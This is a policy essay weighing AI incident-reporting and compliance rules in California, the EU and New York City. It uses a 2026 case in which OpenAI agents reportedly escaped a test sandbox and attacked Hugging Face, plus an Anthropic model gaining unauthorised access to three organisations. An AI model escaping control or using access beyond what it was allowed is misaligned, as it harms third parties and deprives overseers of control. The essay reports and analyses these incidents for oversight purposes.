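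The hardest condition to meet is the increased risk of catastrophe, because the attack did limited financial damage. A state emergency official said at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The official could not have considered the METR and Redwood findings, which came out later that month. But the state's emergency office defended its position, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable.

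The event therefore seems to have gone uncovered because of the law's definition of an incident, not its compute threshold. That definition was too narrow from the start. New York and Illinois copied it word for word, so their laws, due to take effect in January 2027, have the same gap. Dickinson and Frazier warned about this kind of copying, although here it spread a rule that requires too little.

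Under the definition, a company must also settle the most difficult questions before it tells anyone what happened. Its staff have to decide whether a model's behaviour was deceptive and whether it pointed to a future catastrophe, often with incomplete evidence and a reason to answer no. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should produce the information needed for such judgements. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if no harm followed. They would also let an agency adjust the list of reportable events as people learn which ones matter.

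A wider definition would have helped less with the July attack than with earlier events. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, and SB 53 gives companies 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. But OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, and reporters later linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A duty to report near misses might have alerted officials before July, though the existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

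Voluntary disclosure had limits too. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded to the failure. The public learned much less about OpenAI's actions than about those of the agents.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible but uncertain, because the vetoed bill counted a model acting on its own or a failure of a developer's controls as an incident only if it increased the risk of critical harm. The bill's mandatory audits might have helped more than its reporting requirement, since an auditor could have examined the sandbox before the agents escaped.

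The special statute did not cover the attack, but on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over it under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking a court order, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state, and that every major AI laboratory faced the same problem.

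Dickinson could fairly cite this lawsuit as evidence that broad, old laws can handle a new technology. But the state learned of the 80 episodes only after an attack on another company prompted an investigation, and according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A reporting duty that covered loss of control without injury would have given officials many of these facts earlier and without a lawsuit.

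### What the European rules changed

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk are heavier than California's. Companies can show that they comply with them by signing the Code of Practice. Its signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance another way.

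It is unclear how much signing the Code matters. Meta was among the five companies that produced fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, so the binding laws may have had more influence than the signature. The Code does go into more detail than most companies had chosen to. It requires a provider to name who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who checks that this works, and to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, offers a checklist for dividing up these responsibilities because they are where clarification is most needed. Companies could therefore still have reasonable questions about what the Code required fifteen months after it appeared.

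Some companies are now promising more than the rules demand. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with desks and company laptops who may publish what they find. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what he described was already law in Europe. That comparison holds better for the general aim than for embedded evaluators, because the Act requires testing and risk assessment but doesn't give outsiders a desk inside the company or a right to publish.

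Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Other officials also work on enforcement, but 36 is a small number of people to evaluate such complex software.

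The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. The office may have sent them in more than one batch. If all the companies reply in detail, the evaluation unit will have about one person per company to read the answers.

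The Hugging Face attack also tested the European rules. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI about the attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

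Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). For one thing, it is unclear whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI had released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the other, and the attack happened during an internal test. A court might decide that testing a product before release is part of the provider's duties, or that the Act does not cover a model nobody can buy.

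The AI Office's questions were useful despite this doubt. A company that refuses to answer risks a fine for the refusal alone, so officials could ask for facts before settling what the law required. California's emergency office, by contrast, decided that no report was due. The Commission has so far spoken publicly of requests and warnings, and it may take years to learn whether its powers to fine companies or withdraw models have much effect.

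### A hiring law that produced few audits

New York City's Local Law 144 had a much weaker result. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18, or fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

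The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets the definition if, for example, the employer relies on its score alone or gives the score more weight than any other factor. An employer that treats the score as one consideration among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An investigator who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't know whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one that falls outside the definition or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

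Employers also had a reason to interpret the definition narrowly, because an audit showing a large gap between groups could help a rejected applicant sue. Officials did little to check employers' interpretations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

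Local Law 144, which had no compute threshold, failed mainly because employers decided for themselves whether it covered them, not because hiring software changed. A numerical threshold can avoid this problem better than a flexible description, even as the number ages. Outsiders may not know exactly how much compute a developer used, but they know that a handful of very large companies are above California's threshold, so they would notice a missing framework. SB 53's definition of an incident has much the same weakness as the hiring law, because a company can decide privately that nothing reportable happened.

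### What compliance costs

Most published cost figures are forecasts, and they largely concern the EU's rules for high-risk uses, which won't apply until December 2027.

| Who produced the figure | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | Meeting the requirements for one high-risk system worth about €170,000 | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| European Commission, 2021 | Checking that such a system complies | €3,000 to €7,500 |
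| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | The draft AI Act's cost to the European economy over five years | €31 billion |
| European Commission, 2025 | Saving from postponing the high-risk rules | €68 million to €204 million a year |

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of most technology regulation, reached its total by applying a high compliance-cost rate to all AI investment. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the strict rules would cover only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems. Applying that share to the total gives about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. The Commission has its own interest in the result, since it was defending a proposal in 2021 and promoting cuts to it in 2025.

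None of these figures covers the duties on frontier developers, but a rough calculation can indicate what those duties cost. If a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year employed ten people full time on compliance, at $300,000 a year each, it would spend $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of its revenue. The share falls as revenue grows, unless the work grows too. The European duties probably cost more, because they require testing and security as well as documents. They also apply to companies with much less revenue.

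The maximum penalty affects how seriously companies take these duties. At the same revenue, California's maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue per violation, and the EU's is about 3 per cent. A very large company could treat a single California fine as a minor expense, though the bad publicity would probably still matter.

Complying takes up some of safety staff's time. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a generally favourable commentary from a free-market think tank, cautions that requiring large developers to file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed could bury real warnings in routine paperwork. Arnold and Llerena see some advantage in regular reports, because a company that must report before each release may rush its tests to meet a launch date. Letting a company file a one-line report when nothing has changed could address both concerns.

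### Whether companies would have acted anyway

Much of what these laws require was already common practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, found that the stricter state bills failed while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Companies that had published safety policies since 2023 might well have kept doing so without SB 53, so the existence of such a policy in 2026 is weak evidence that the law worked.

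The duties that companies had not already taken on are better evidence. Before SB 53, companies did not routinely send summaries of their internal models' risks to a state, and they did not have to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Any useful information from these duties is probably due to the law. Unfortunately, the public can't see the results of these duties.

Comparing developers that SB 53 covers with those just below its thresholds would not show clearly what the law changed, because the smaller companies differ in many other ways. Californian and European rules also began to apply to the largest developers within a few months of each other, and these companies sell the same models in both places, so it is hard to say which law caused a change.

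Harm that a law prevents is even harder to observe. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and a law cuts that to 1 per cent. Even over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe would be 82 per cent without the law and 90 per cent with it. Halving the annual risk would be extremely valuable, but the law's record would look almost the same as a useless law's.

Near misses happen often enough to measure. If OpenAI lost control of its agents 80 times in one period and 40 in the next, officials would have reason to think something had improved. They would also need to know how many tests the company ran and how carefully it looked, because better monitoring can raise the count while the danger falls. SB 53 does not cover most near misses, so it doesn't provide the evidence that could have shown soonest whether the law was working.

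### What outlasts a rule's fit

Some of these benefits would survive even if the rules' thresholds or categories no longer covered the right models. An incident record remains available after the law that produced it goes out of date. It loses some value as models change, but a description of how agents escaped a sandbox in 2026 can still help people design later sandboxes. People who have learned to read such reports can also use that skill under a new rule.

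The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that California's Attorney General is hiring AI specialists for an oversight programme. Their expertise is useful for enforcing general law as well as SB 53. In Europe, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office gave an advisory forum a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had complained that nobody had the job of following such developments. The AI Office now appears to be doing it.

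Other benefits depend on the rule still covering the right companies. If a leading developer's models fall below the compute threshold, the developer no longer has to give the state a framework, a report or answers about its internal tests. The state can keep the documents it already has, but it stops receiving them from the company whose information it needs most.

| Benefit | What happens if the threshold misses the leading models |
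|---|---|
| Past incident reports and risk summaries | Remain, but become less relevant as models change |
| Officials' expertise | Remains while the government keeps its staff |
| An office and procedure for receiving reports | Remain, and a later law can use them |
| Published frameworks | Remain public, but the company no longer has to follow them |
| New incident reports | Stop, unless the company sends them voluntarily |
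| Compulsory testing and security, in the EU | Stop, unless the Commission designates the model |

A threshold that covers too many models still provides all these benefits, although companies and officials pay more for them each year. If it misses the leading models, all that remains is what the government has already learned and built. Most growth in training compute pushes the current thresholds towards covering too many models, but a leading model can also fall below one, as GPT-5 did.

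Even the lasting benefits of imperfect laws have to be maintained. Governments can train experts through these laws and then lose them to the companies the laws cover, which usually pay much more. The report by Ziosi and colleagues on implementing SB 53 lists where its contributors now work. One has joined California's emergency office, which receives the incident reports, but another has gone to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI.
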